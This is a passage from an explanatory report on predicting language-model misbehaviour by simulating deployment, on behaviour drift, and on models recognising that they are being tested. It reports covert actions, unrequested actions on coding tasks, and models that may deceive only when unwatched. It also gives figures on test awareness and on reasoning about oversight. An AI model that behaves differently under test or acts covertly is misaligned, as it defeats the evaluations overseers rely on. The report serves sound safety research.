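The first two forecasts were good, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error across several releases, a factor of 1.5.

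Williams and colleagues compared the simulation method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the existing tests seven times.

A simpler baseline, which predicted that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better than the baseline on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor for those behaviours, and a developer cannot know beforehand which rates will change.

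To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulator and compared the results with the model's real behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulator and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, though the old and new conversations were only months apart.

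In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a much larger gap by replaying public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report an average error factor of 2.44 with this older data, compared with 1.75 with recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks than for other behaviours. The old conversations were mostly short chats, so they contained little tool use and few long tasks.

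The method also covers only behaviours that someone has thought to count, or that an automated search finds among the simulated responses. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only in the full range of real use. Williams and colleagues found that a search of simulated responses would have revealed the calculator behaviour before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so it is weak evidence that the search would catch others. OpenAI also says the simulation cannot measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

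### Actors that change

A forecast that is accurate for the system an observer studied can be wrong for the one now in use. Developers often retrain language models, sometimes without changing the name. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 while the July versions remained in use in some of its products, so recordings labelled "GPT-5.6" could come from different controllers. Newer versions also do not always behave better. In OpenAI's tests on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 took unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

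A model's behaviour can also change while it is in use. Williams and colleagues measured unwanted behaviour each week and found that it often varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. They could not separate the causes, which include changes in what people asked and in the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model. To an outside observer, those instructions are part of the controller, so changing them can make a forecast out of date even if the network's weights stay the same.

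An actor that learns from experience poses the same problem continuously, so the observer has to keep checking forecasts against recent behaviour and refit the model when errors grow.

### Actors that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose one language model never deceives users, and another deceives them only when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. Both give the same results in every recognisable test, so more tests of that kind cannot distinguish them.

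In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that additional training had reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. They warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this kind of test awareness has already influenced some test results.

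Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. Monitoring models also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and, separately, for any reasoning about how it was being overseen or scored.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
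|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Conventional tests were almost always recognisable, often from their format alone. But the coding results show that a test can be recognisable without the model mentioning it in its reasoning. The 26.80% rate for tests of covert misbehaviour comes largely from one test, which accounted for more than half of the runs and had a rate of 43.68%. In 12 of the other 14 tests, the rate was below 3%. All these figures describe a single model, so they do not show whether awareness is increasing over time.

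Replayed conversations produced rates close to those in real use, which is good evidence that they reduce the problem. However, two of the three measures and several of the checks for unwanted behaviour depend on the model's written reasoning being honest and readable. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI lists awareness of testing as a limitation of its alignment results and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.
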